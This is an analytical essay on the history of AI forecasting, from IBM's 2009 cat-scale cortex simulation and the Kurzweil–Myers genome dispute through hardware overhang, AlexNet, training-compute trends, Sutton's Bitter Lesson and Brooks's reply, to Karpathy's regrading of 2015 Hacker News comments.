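Kurzweil expected a machine with human intelligence by 2029 and proposed to copy its software from the brain. That plan needs a computer fast enough to simulate a brain, and enough knowledge of brains to program the simulation. In November 2009, IBM seemed to show that computers were nearly fast enough, with a simulation that had more neurons than a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

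### A simulation the size of a cat's cortex

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California presented the simulation at a supercomputing conference, and Modha announced it in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* (2009). The group's program, C2, ran on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer called Dawn. It simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory, according to *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009).

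Memory limited the size of the simulations. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported that its two simulations effectively filled Dawn's memory. That works out at about 14 bytes per synapse, where Moravec had allowed one. At 14 bytes each, the 100 trillion synapses that Moravec assumed for the human brain would need 1.4 petabytes, ten times Dawn's memory.

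Accounts of the speed differ. Vu, writing for a laboratory that took part, called the simulation "near real-time". A press report that readers quoted in Slashdot's *A Skeptical Reaction To IBM's Cat Brain Simulation Claims* (2009) said it ran 100 times slower than a cat's brain.

Vu also wrote that simulating a human cortex in real time would take more than an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a thousand times the speed of the fastest supercomputers of 2009. An exaflop is ten thousand times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain and a hundred times Kurzweil's. Moravec had assumed efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons, whereas C2 simulated every neuron. A factor of ten thousand is about 13 doublings, so it delays the date given by the brain-equivalence formula by 13 years if computing power doubles every year and by 27 if it doubles every two. Other estimates from the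 period were lower. A Wired article quoted by Rennie (2010) put the minimum at 36.8 petaflops, about a twenty-seventh of an exaflop.

C2 could reach its size because its neurons were very simple. Neuroscientists call them point neurons, since they have no shape. In the textbook version, the whole cell has a single voltage V, which obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I.

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, V₀ is the voltage at rest, R is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. A real neuron has branches, and its voltage varies along them. Its membrane contains many kinds of ion channel, pores that open and close to let charged atoms through, so the branches can process signals before they reach the cell body. A Slashdot reader who simulated neurons for a living said that accurately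 simulating a few seconds of a single neuron's activity could take a supercomputer from several minutes to several hours.

### Markram's letter

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, thought these omissions were fatal. He led Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, and had previously been IBM's partner. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* dates the partnership to 2005, when IBM wanted to show off its Blue Gene/L by simulating the brain on it. Relations soured after Modha started a competing project at IBM.

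Within days of the announcement, Markram sent IBM's chief technical officer an open letter and copied in many reporters. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, reported in Scientific American that Markram accused Modha of "mass deception" and called the paper a hoax and a scam. Markram says in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) that point neurons leave out 99.999 per cent of the brain, including branches, detailed ion channels and realistic synapses.

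Modha had already told reporters that the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. The article described the computing prize as deserved. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a competing team, pointed out that the workload varied by only 0.3 per cent across all the processors, which is hard to achieve.

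The paper's claims were about numbers of neurons and the performance of a computer, so "hoax" is the wrong word for it. The word fits some of the publicity better. Vu announced the result as significant progress towards a system that would emulate the brain's abilities for perception, action and cognition. Simulating a billion simple neurons is not evidence of such progress, and nobody had shown that C2 could do anything a cat can do.

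Slashdot's readers mostly sided with Markram, but some questioned how much of a real neuron's detail intelligence required. A reader called toppavak described C2 as a large artificial neural network, relatively trivial to run on a big enough computer, and agreed that it could not match any mammal's brain. Zackbass replied that nobody knew what a real neuron's complications had to do with intelligence, so nobody could say that simpler networks would fail. Rod Frey compared the problem to physics, where people predict a metal's behaviour without simulating every atom, but he conceded that brain science had no comparable higher-level theory yet. James Olds, a neuroscientist, made a similar point to IEEE Spectrum, saying that although Markram thought the neuron was the basic unit, it might equally be the ion channel or some part of the synapse.

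The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is a better test of what was missing. In a Slashdot thread on Kurzweil (2010), a reader called careysub listed its known connections: 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 direct electrical junctions and 1,410 links to muscles. Biologists had mapped almost all of them, yet careysub said that nobody could simulate the worm's nervous system, and Chandler had told IEEE Spectrum the same in 2009. C2 had more than three million times as many neurons, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the failure, at least for simple models of the neurons. Researchers didn't know enough about how the worm's neurons and connections behave, which the wiring diagram doesn't show.

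### Markram's ten years

Markram believed that brains could be simulated. In 2009, the year of his letter, he announced that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would talk back to him. He disagreed with Modha about how much detail a simulation needed, and expected his own to have enough by 2019.

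Markram got the chance to try in 2013, when the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. A mediator's report supported many of the complaints, Markram lost executive control, and the project turned to building shared databases, software and computing services for brain research. It ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain. In 2015 Blue Brain, which Markram continued to run separately, published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, roughly one three-millionth of the number in a human brain.

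The reorganisation makes this an imperfect test, because the project stopped trying to do what Markram had promised. But the hardware did arrive when a supercomputer passed an exaflop in 2022, and neuroscientists still lacked the measurements and theory to simulate a human brain accurately on it.

Modha's group instead turned to chip design. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Compass*, described a simulator for TrueNorth, a planned IBM chip architecture that borrowed the brain's organisation of neurons and synapses to save power and space. Engineers can judge such a chip by what it computes and how much power it uses, whether or not it resembles any animal's brain.

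### Twenty-five million bytes

If the design of the brain is short, copying it should be easier than the sheer number of synapses suggests. Kurzweil made this argument at a conference in August 2010, and Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported his arithmetic:

- He counted the three billion base pairs of the human genome as six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
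- Removing repetition and compressing the rest without loss leaves about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough. The first step, converting three billion letters of DNA to six billion bits, is correct because a choice among four letters carries two bits. A Slashdot reader disputed this step on the grounds that DNA has four letters and computers use two digits.

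PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, disputed the interpretation of the numbers. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the genome is data, and that the program for a brain is the development of the embryo, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control cell growth by interacting with several other proteins, which biologists had learned from experiments because nobody could work it out from the sequence.

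Kurzweil replied that Myers had relied on an inaccurate press report. Kurzweil said he had predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes him as denying that he had proposed to work from the genome. He expected that understanding to come from scans, studies of single neurons and other research, and had mentioned the genome only to rebut people who thought a brain would take trillions of lines of code. A reader who had attended the talk confirmed both corrections.

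This leaves a narrower claim, that the genome puts an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design. Several forum readers found the weak point in it. In MetaFilter's *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), Malor observed that a program can be short when the processor running it has powerful functions built in, and that a cell is a far more elaborate processor than any computer. Another participant, zippy, brought up Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Putting the two points together, the shortest program for a particular brain has a length K that satisfies

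K ≤ G + M + E,

where G is the compressed genome, M is a description of the cell and the chemistry that interpret it, and E is whatever information comes in from the womb and from later experience. (A small constant, for the instructions that join the parts, makes no practical difference.) Kurzweil counted only half of G.

How much that matters depends on M and E. The laws of chemistry may be short, but a program that grew a brain from them would have to follow every molecule, which no computer could do. E is certainly large for an adult. A MetaFilter reader, dongolier, thought Kurzweil was wrong by at least seven orders of magnitude because a brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. But Kurzweil was estimating only the size of the brain's design, which excludes what a person has learned. As taylorius wrote on Slashdot, a million lines of code would need to contain only the general architecture and the rules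 by which it adapts, and the connections could fill terabytes of working memory.

Myers's second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compared the genome to an Intel processor. Nobody can work out the size of the operating systems and games that people run on a chip by counting its transistors. The comparison shows why E can't be left out, but not that E must contain the ability to learn, which is the part an AI designer would most want to copy. Some anatomy also supported Kurzweil, since the brain repeats its structures. He described a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum. Myers agreed that structures repeat but said that the differences between individual neurons matter too.

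Even a correct limit on the length of a program that simulates the brain would be little help in predicting when it could be written. A Slashdot reader, Rich0, gave the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape. A picture of it might take 20 kilobytes and the formula well under one, but knowing the formula is not the same as understanding the shape, and working out the formula from the shape is harder still. Another reader predicted that a brain simulation program would be only a few hundred or a few thousand lines long, and that the people who wrote it would not understand what it grew into.

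A short program can be extremely hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, a number with about sixty million digits. Nobody would try them blindly, but we can't tell from the file size how much faster a cleverer search would be. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position between the two men and identified a more damaging gap in Kurzweil's argument, which was that he had never estimated how much of the brain scientists already understood. Without that starting point, even a fast growth rate for knowledge can't be used to predict a date.

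### The complexity brake

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves turned that gap into a general case against Kurzweil's timetable. Their article, *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises, which come to roughly this:

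1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. They have barely begun, and discoveries come irregularly.
4. Duplication is unlikely by 2045, because even a good scan does not reveal how the scanned parts behave.
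5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from doing it and is not speeding up exponentially.

The "complexity brake" links the last three premises. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more effort. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) picked out a passage in which Allen and Greaves say that the structure of the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it.

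A small model shows what such a brake would do. Suppose that the resources for research grow as e^(gt), and that the cost of the next unit of understanding grows as e^(hU), where U is the understanding reached so far. Then

dU/dt = e^(gt − hU),

and, starting from U = 0, the solution is

U = (1/h) · ln[1 + (h/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

After a while this is nearly a straight line with slope g/h. Exponentially growing effort therefore produces steady progress, rather than the acceleration Kurzweil needed or a halt. Whether steady progress reaches its goal by 2045 depends on how far away the goal is, and Allen and Greaves had no measurement of that either. AI Impacts made this criticism of the whole article, since calling progress slow and the distance long does not show whether the goal will be reached by a given year.

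The premises are also weaker together than they look one at a time. If each of the three routes independently had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by 2045, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Allen and Greaves could answer that the routes are not independent because the same complexity brake slows all of them, but their conclusion would then depend on that brake.

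Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He returned to the genome, arguing that a brain in which every circuit had its own separate design would need far more information than the genome can hold. That argument was about how much there was to discover, not how hard it would be to discover. He also denied that software was standing still, noting that on one industrial planning problem, better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold gain between 1988 and 2003, while faster processors had brought a thousandfold gain. This is good evidence against a general brake on software, but the planning problem was precisely defined throughout, so researchers always knew what they were trying to speed up. Nobody had a comparable definition of understanding a brain.

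### Is understanding necessary?

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the blogger Lincoln Cannon rejected the premise that people have to understand the brain first, arguing that scanning lets them model and simulate systems they do not understand. The argument has some merit, since a person can copy a book in an unknown language by reproducing the letters.

But someone copying a brain still has to know which details matter. Allen and Greaves had anticipated the objection by comparing a brain scan to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight without knowing how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the comparison. A Slashdot reader called tucuxi had made a similar point about emulators, programs that imitate old computers. An emulator doesn't need to simulate electrons, because its author knows which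 higher-level rules the electrons carry out. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't safely leave anything out. Copying a brain without a theory of thought is therefore conceivable, but it requires either a very good theory of neurons or a simulation of almost everything inside them, which would take far more computing power. The roundworm's nervous system has been mapped but still not simulated, which supports Allen and Greaves on this point.

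When someone posted the article to LessWrong under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one reader was more hopeful about scanning. Researchers mapping the wiring of a mouse brain could already reconstruct samples of it with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and the reader expected no prohibitive obstacle in the next 25 years. Others asked whether anyone had tested the method on fresh data, and the reader said yes. They also asked whether a wiring diagram would need to include the strength of each connection. The reader thought it would, along with how those strengths change.

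Another reader in the thread raised a stronger objection to the article, saying that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. The same complaint applies to Kurzweil. Only Premise 5, on building AI from scratch, covers machines unlike brains, and it has the least support in the article. It also proved the most important, because the systems that advanced furthest after 2012 learned from data, without a brain scan or a theory of human cognition.

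The thread's title also annoyed people. One commenter objected to the words "on schedule", saying that more people on the site believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's schedule. Another agreed and thought the remark was barely hyperbole. A LessWrong reviewer similarly wrote in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* that Kurzweil's books and public persona had long been a main reason for not taking the subject seriously. These are only a few people's comments, but researchers close to the site took a similar position in print. In a paper on what might follow human-level AI, Muehlhauser (2012) declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines the progress of software.

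### Late software and spare hardware

Readers who rejected Kurzweil's schedule did not necessarily find the alternative reassuring. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, who had argued with Moravec over the retina in 1998, asked what would follow if the sceptics were right that software was the obstacle. They started from a version of the brain-equivalence argument that allows the software two decades to follow the hardware, which probably puts human-level AI before 2060.

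In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk, Sandberg (2010) thought the doubtful step was the one from hardware to software. Faster machines had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and the use of large data sets, but better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable growth in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggested that AI might depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, progress would be slow and hard to predict, and 10,000 people working for a year would probably achieve no more than 1,000 working for ten.

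Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If hardware is holding AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, with little computing power left for more copies. If software is holding it back, computers will have been powerful enough long before the software works, and its owners can then immediately run it very fast or in many copies. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang".

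The longer the software lags behind the hardware, the larger the overhang. Suppose a project can afford enough computing for one human-level system in a certain year, and the software arrives L years later. If the computing that the project's budget buys doubles every T years, the project can run 2^(L/T) copies when the software arrives.

| Delay in the software | Copies if computing doubles every 18 months | Copies if it doubles every two years |
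|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | About 100 | 32 |
| 20 years | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30 years | About a million | About 33,000 |

Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, similarly concluded that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by the time it is written may be able to run AI much faster than people think. AGI would then come later than the hardware optimists expected, but the change would be more abrupt. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a singularity that was both late and gradual. He also thought a late singularity would be more dangerous, because years of disappointing results would leave societies unprepared. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a remedy, though he doubted that anyone would want to. He also mentioned speeding up research on copying brains, in the hope that hardware would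 limit this route and so make its arrival less sudden.

The argument has two gaps. The first, on the hardware side, is its assumption that making the first system takes no more computing power than running it. Moravec had expected manufacturers to train a robot's software on machines a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own processor. A project that owned such a machine could run a thousand copies on the day training ended, even if the software had not been delayed. An early AGI could therefore also arrive with a large overhang.

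On the software side, the reason to expect AGI late is also a reason to doubt the explosion. If ten times as many human researchers can't make ideas arrive ten times as fast, ten thousand copies of an artificial researcher may not either. Running each copy faster would shorten the thinking, but it would still have to wait for the results of experiments, which Sandberg had listed among the bottlenecks. The more of those experiments that can run inside a computer, the more abrupt the change would be.

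## 2012 to 2019: graphics chips and the return of neural networks

In the autumn of 2012 a program called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including dozens of breeds of dog, with five guesses for each picture. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven copies of AlexNet and missed the right answer on 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A single copy missed about 18 per cent. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Training one copy took five to six days on two graphics cards of the kind people bought to play video games.

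### Why a games chip suits a neural network

AlexNet is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit takes the outputs x₁, x₂ and so on of units in the layer below, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of pictures through the network, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move, and adjusts each one slightly. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and its training went through 1.2 million labelled photographs about 90 times.

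Nearly all the work in a neural network is multiplication and addition, and no unit has to wait for the others in its layer. Engineers design ordinary processors to run one long chain of varied instructions quickly. A graphics chip has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, so it has hundreds of small arithmetic circuits that do the same operation on different numbers at once. In 2007 a Slashdot reader had warned that programmers could not split most programs among many cores, but neural networks were an exception.

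This mattered because single processors were no longer speeding up as quickly as they once had. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. For decades, when engineers shrank every dimension by a factor of k, they also cut the voltage by k. C fell by the same factor and f could rise by it, so each transistor used 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors fitted in the same area, the chip got no hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2006, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current. From then on, doubling the number of transistors in an area and speeding them up as before would have doubled the heat, so designers held the speed roughly steady and added more arithmetic units.

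### An old method and some new tricks

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in its study *AI and compute* (2018). Two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations when they run for five and a half days at a third of that speed. Counting the operations in the network gives almost the same answer. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain performs that many operations in about 83 minutes.

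The estimate helps to settle the 1976 dispute between McCarthy and Moravec over whether a slow computer was enough for machine vision. AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion operations to label one picture, which a computer doing a million operations a second could finish in 25 minutes, given enough memory. But training AlexNet at that speed would take more than 15,000 years, and the 500-MIPS machines of 1998 would have needed about 30 years. McCarthy was right that a slow computer could run a good vision program, but finding that program by learning required far more computing power than anyone had in 1976.

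Researchers were already training networks by working backwards from the error in the 1980s, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group had a convolutional network that read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights all over a picture, so it does not have to learn what an ear looks like separately for each part of the picture. AlexNet was a much larger convolutional network. Its makers thought they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger data sets, much as Moravec had expected learning to overtake hand-tuning once computers were fast enough.

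Sceptics could point out that AlexNet needed more than computing power. Its units output zero for any negative input and passed positive inputs on unchanged, and a small test network built from them learned six times as fast as one with the older S-shaped units. During training, the program randomly switched off half the units in some layers, which discouraged the network from memorising the pictures. The training photographs came from the Web, thousands of paid workers labelled them, and nobody could have predicted this dataset from trends in hardware. AlexNet could also only name what was in a picture, so its success in the contest did not contradict Aaronson's 2008 claim that AI could flourish without coming near its final goal. The result was good evidence that learning could turn computing power into ability on at least one task, but very little evidence about when AGI would arrive.

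### Ten times more computing every year

OpenAI compared AlexNet with the largest experiments of the following years. The biggest was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in 2017 surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its training took about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet's, which is some eighteen doublings in about five years, or one every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, the training compute of prominent learning systems had doubled about every two years. At that rate, the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have been only sevenfold.

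Better chips accounted for a small part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most large results came from one to eight graphics chips. For the next two years they came from 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Then researchers learned to process much larger batches of examples at once, and Google built chips designed for neural networks. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, it becomes 3 to 18 times cheaper in five years, so bigger budgets account for roughly a factor of 17,000 or more.

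The trend in computing per dollar did not predict how much computing AI researchers would use, because they had been using so little of what the world could afford. This is awkward for hardware optimists, though not in the way sceptics had expected.

AlphaGo Zero's training used as much computing as about fifty years of human thought, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, yet the program could only play Go. Either his estimate was much too low or computing power alone was not enough. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little computing. Training the transformer introduced in 2017, the network design behind most later language models, took about one twenty-thousandth as much computing as training AlphaGo Zero.

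### How long anyone could pay for it

If the growth came mainly from spending, it had to slow when the money ran short. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put the cost of the AlphaGo Zero experiment at about $10 million. Computing in the largest experiments was growing about elevenfold a year while its price fell slowly, so the bill was growing six- to ninefold. Carey assumed that a company such as Google or Amazon could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about its yearly research budget, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak, and would reach its limit in five or six. Chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. (Carey's formula contains a small slip that makes costs grow too slowly, but correcting it brings the dates forward by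 six months at most.)

OpenAI had also said that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Its co-founder Greg Brockman went further in 2018, when he told a committee of Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction.

After AlphaGo Zero, training compute grew far more slowly than one doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, the largest model of that month would have used about 4,500 times as much. It would have used only a twentieth as much as GPT-4 if growth had returned to one doubling every two years.

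OpenAI's choice of examples also exaggerated the trend. AlphaGo Zero used most of its computing to simulate games to learn from, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, treats it as an outlier. Among models in the top ten for training compute at release, growth from 2010 to mid-2020 was about sevenfold a year. Without the two largest AlphaGo systems, it fell to roughly fourfold after 2018, though the exact rate and date of the slowdown depend on how the curve is fitted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Carey was right that the rate could not last. But money had not run out by late 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

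Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that OpenAI's numbers gave a reason for pessimism even if spending could keep growing. If people had not realised how fast the computing used in AI was growing, they had overestimated how much progress a given increase in computing produced. The progress since AlexNet had taken eighteen doublings, where Moore's law would have supplied about three, so each doubling had produced only about a sixth as much progress as they thought. Garfinkel expected progress to slow when spending did, and expected AI's abilities to be disappointing at that point. He noted that people in most sciences take rapidly rising costs as a bad sign.

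The arithmetic is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who took the chart alone as evidence that AGI was near. But it does not show how much the next doubling of computing power will improve AI. A capability may appear only above some threshold, and Garfinkel granted that someone could argue this way from estimates of the brain's computing power, though he doubted that every step would be convincing. Growth in computing did slow after 2018, but AI kept improving quickly, and from 2020 researchers could use scaling laws to measure the gain from each doubling. Garfinkel also returned to a question that Hanson had put to Moravec twenty years earlier, which was whether progress depends on the computing power available to a typical good researcher. If it does, the chart should plot that instead of the largest experiment in the world.

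### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton had worked for decades on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that AI researchers kept making the same mistake. His argument has four premises:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so within a little more than the length of a research project far more of it becomes available.
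2. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but then progress levels off, partly because the knowledge makes the program harder to scale.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computing grows.
4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, the breakthroughs came from search and learning after researchers had spent years building in what they knew.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build only general methods of discovery into their systems, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. McCarthy had seen Deep Blue's enormous search as a failure to understand chess, but Sutton saw it as the approach that worked. For Sutton, the bitter part of the lesson was the dismay of researchers who had relied on knowledge of chess.

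The first premise would be false if computing had stopped getting cheaper, and the third would be false if learning systems stopped improving however much computing they had. A field in which systems built on hand-built knowledge kept performing best at every scale would count against the second. Sutton's four examples can't rule out such a field, because he chose them himself and all four have clear measures of success. Most of them are also fields that Hanson had described as limited by computing power. The essay gives no date for AGI, so someone sceptical that it is near could accept all of it.

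The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people had only moved the human work elsewhere. His best example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also designed a network for each problem, chose how to train it, and put their knowledge into millions of labels. Even so, the networks lacked things that people have. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error no driver would make, because drivers know that stop signs are red.

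His other premises concerned resources. People learn from a handful of examples, while data sets were reaching billions of examples, and only very large companies could pay for the training. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a brain uses 20. Moore's law was slowing, and some computer architects estimated that a single chip's performance would take twenty years to double.

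Brooks's argument would lose force if one general design worked on many problems, if networks could learn what he thought people must build in without huge amounts of data or computing, or if computing kept getting cheaper. Researchers at Google tested the second condition in 2020, when they applied a transformer to images with much less built-in knowledge of how pictures work. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but when trained on 300 million it matched or beat the best of them and took less computing to train. Brooks was wrong about the computing, but the result supports his point that such systems need huge amounts of data. On price, Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. This is the measure that matters for Sutton's first premise, though Brooks named a different one.

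Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton himself mentioned convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still used. Brooks counted convolution as human ingenuity, along with the work of getting a network to train. Both can be right, since a researcher may need great ingenuity to invent a method that contains very little knowledge of its subject.

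### Marcus's ten concerns and the winter that did not come

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) gave the fullest sceptical account of the period in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He listed ten concerns about deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Among other things, he argued that it needed too much data, transferred badly to new situations, confused correlation with cause, had no good way to use existing knowledge, and could not draw the open-ended inferences that a reader draws from a text. He thought AGI would need deep learning combined with other techniques, including the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

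One of his examples was the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down bricks. Networks had learned to play it extremely well. But when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly higher, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, a trained network did badly. It had learned what to do in familiar scenes but had nothing like a person's idea of a wall. AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of practice. Carey calculated that it played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would need nearly 300 years to play that many.

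These were fair descriptions of the systems of 2018. They are weaker evidence about later systems, because a fault in a small network trained on one game might not persist in a much larger network trained on many kinds of data. Marcus's claim that deep learning had to be supplemented was a prediction, and he later made the same argument against the language models of the 2020s.

Others expected funding to collapse, as it had during the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. In a widely shared blog post of May 2018, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*, the researcher Filip Piekniewski pointed to self-driving cars, which were behind schedule and one of which had recently killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He also used OpenAI's new chart to argue against OpenAI, noting that vision networks were using far more computing than AlexNet but, in his view, had hardly improved in recent years.

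ImageNet was a poor place to look for further improvement, because the winning entry of 2015 missed only 3.6 per cent of the pictures. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, had tested himself on the task and missed 5.1 per cent. Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would take longer than their makers promised. He said that an AI winter, like a stock-market crash, was almost certain to come but impossible to date. No AI winter had come by December 2026.

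### Hacker News in December 2015

By the middle of the decade many programmers followed AI on Hacker News, a forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalled that its front-page posts alone showed "mounting excitement" about deep learning, though he approached the field with "healthy skepticism".

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, describing itself as a non-profit research company and calling existing AI systems impressive but narrow (OpenAI, 2015). It had pledges of $1 billion, according to the press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The Hacker News thread about the announcement drew 1,107 points and 376 comments (Karpathy, 2025, *HN Time Capsule*). The next story, also about OpenAI, had less than a third as many points and a headline about stopping computers from taking over.

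Those votes show great interest in the story, but not what the voters believed about AGI. People could have voted for it because AGI seemed near, because Elon Musk was involved, or because a billion dollars is a lot for a non-profit. They could also be alarmed about AI without expecting AGI soon. One commenter wondered whether giving AI to everyone would be a good thing, which matters whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred.

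Ten years later Karpathy, who had been one of OpenAI's founding researchers, tried to find out which commenters had been right. For *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025), he collected the 30 front-page stories from each day of December 2015, with their comments. He had GPT-5.1, a language model, summarise each of the 930 discussions, look up what happened afterwards, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and grade people from A+ to F. This cost about $58 and took about an hour. A program then averaged each person's grades.

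The grades are useful for finding old arguments but are poor evidence of who could forecast. Karpathy asked the model to name winners and losers in every thread, whether or not anyone had made a prediction, and did not define what counted as one. Karpathy's ranking, the *Hall of Fame*, places some people near the top on only three grades. It records a C for someone who had only submitted a story, with the note that no prediction was visible. A commenter got a B for saying that a certain kind of learning system was not yet as powerful as people. According to the model's note, this was true in 2015 but later systems had closed the gap, which the commenter had not denied.

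Hacker News readers noticed other faults while discussing the project with jasonthorsness and others. tptacek, who ranked second, found an A+ for contributing about one sentence to a thread, and suspected that the model was grading whole threads. Another reader pointed out that predicting tomorrow's sunrise would be accurate but worthless. A fairer test would select the dated predictions before the grader knew the outcomes and give more credit for those that most people had thought unlikely.

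## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws and forecasts from brain-sized computing

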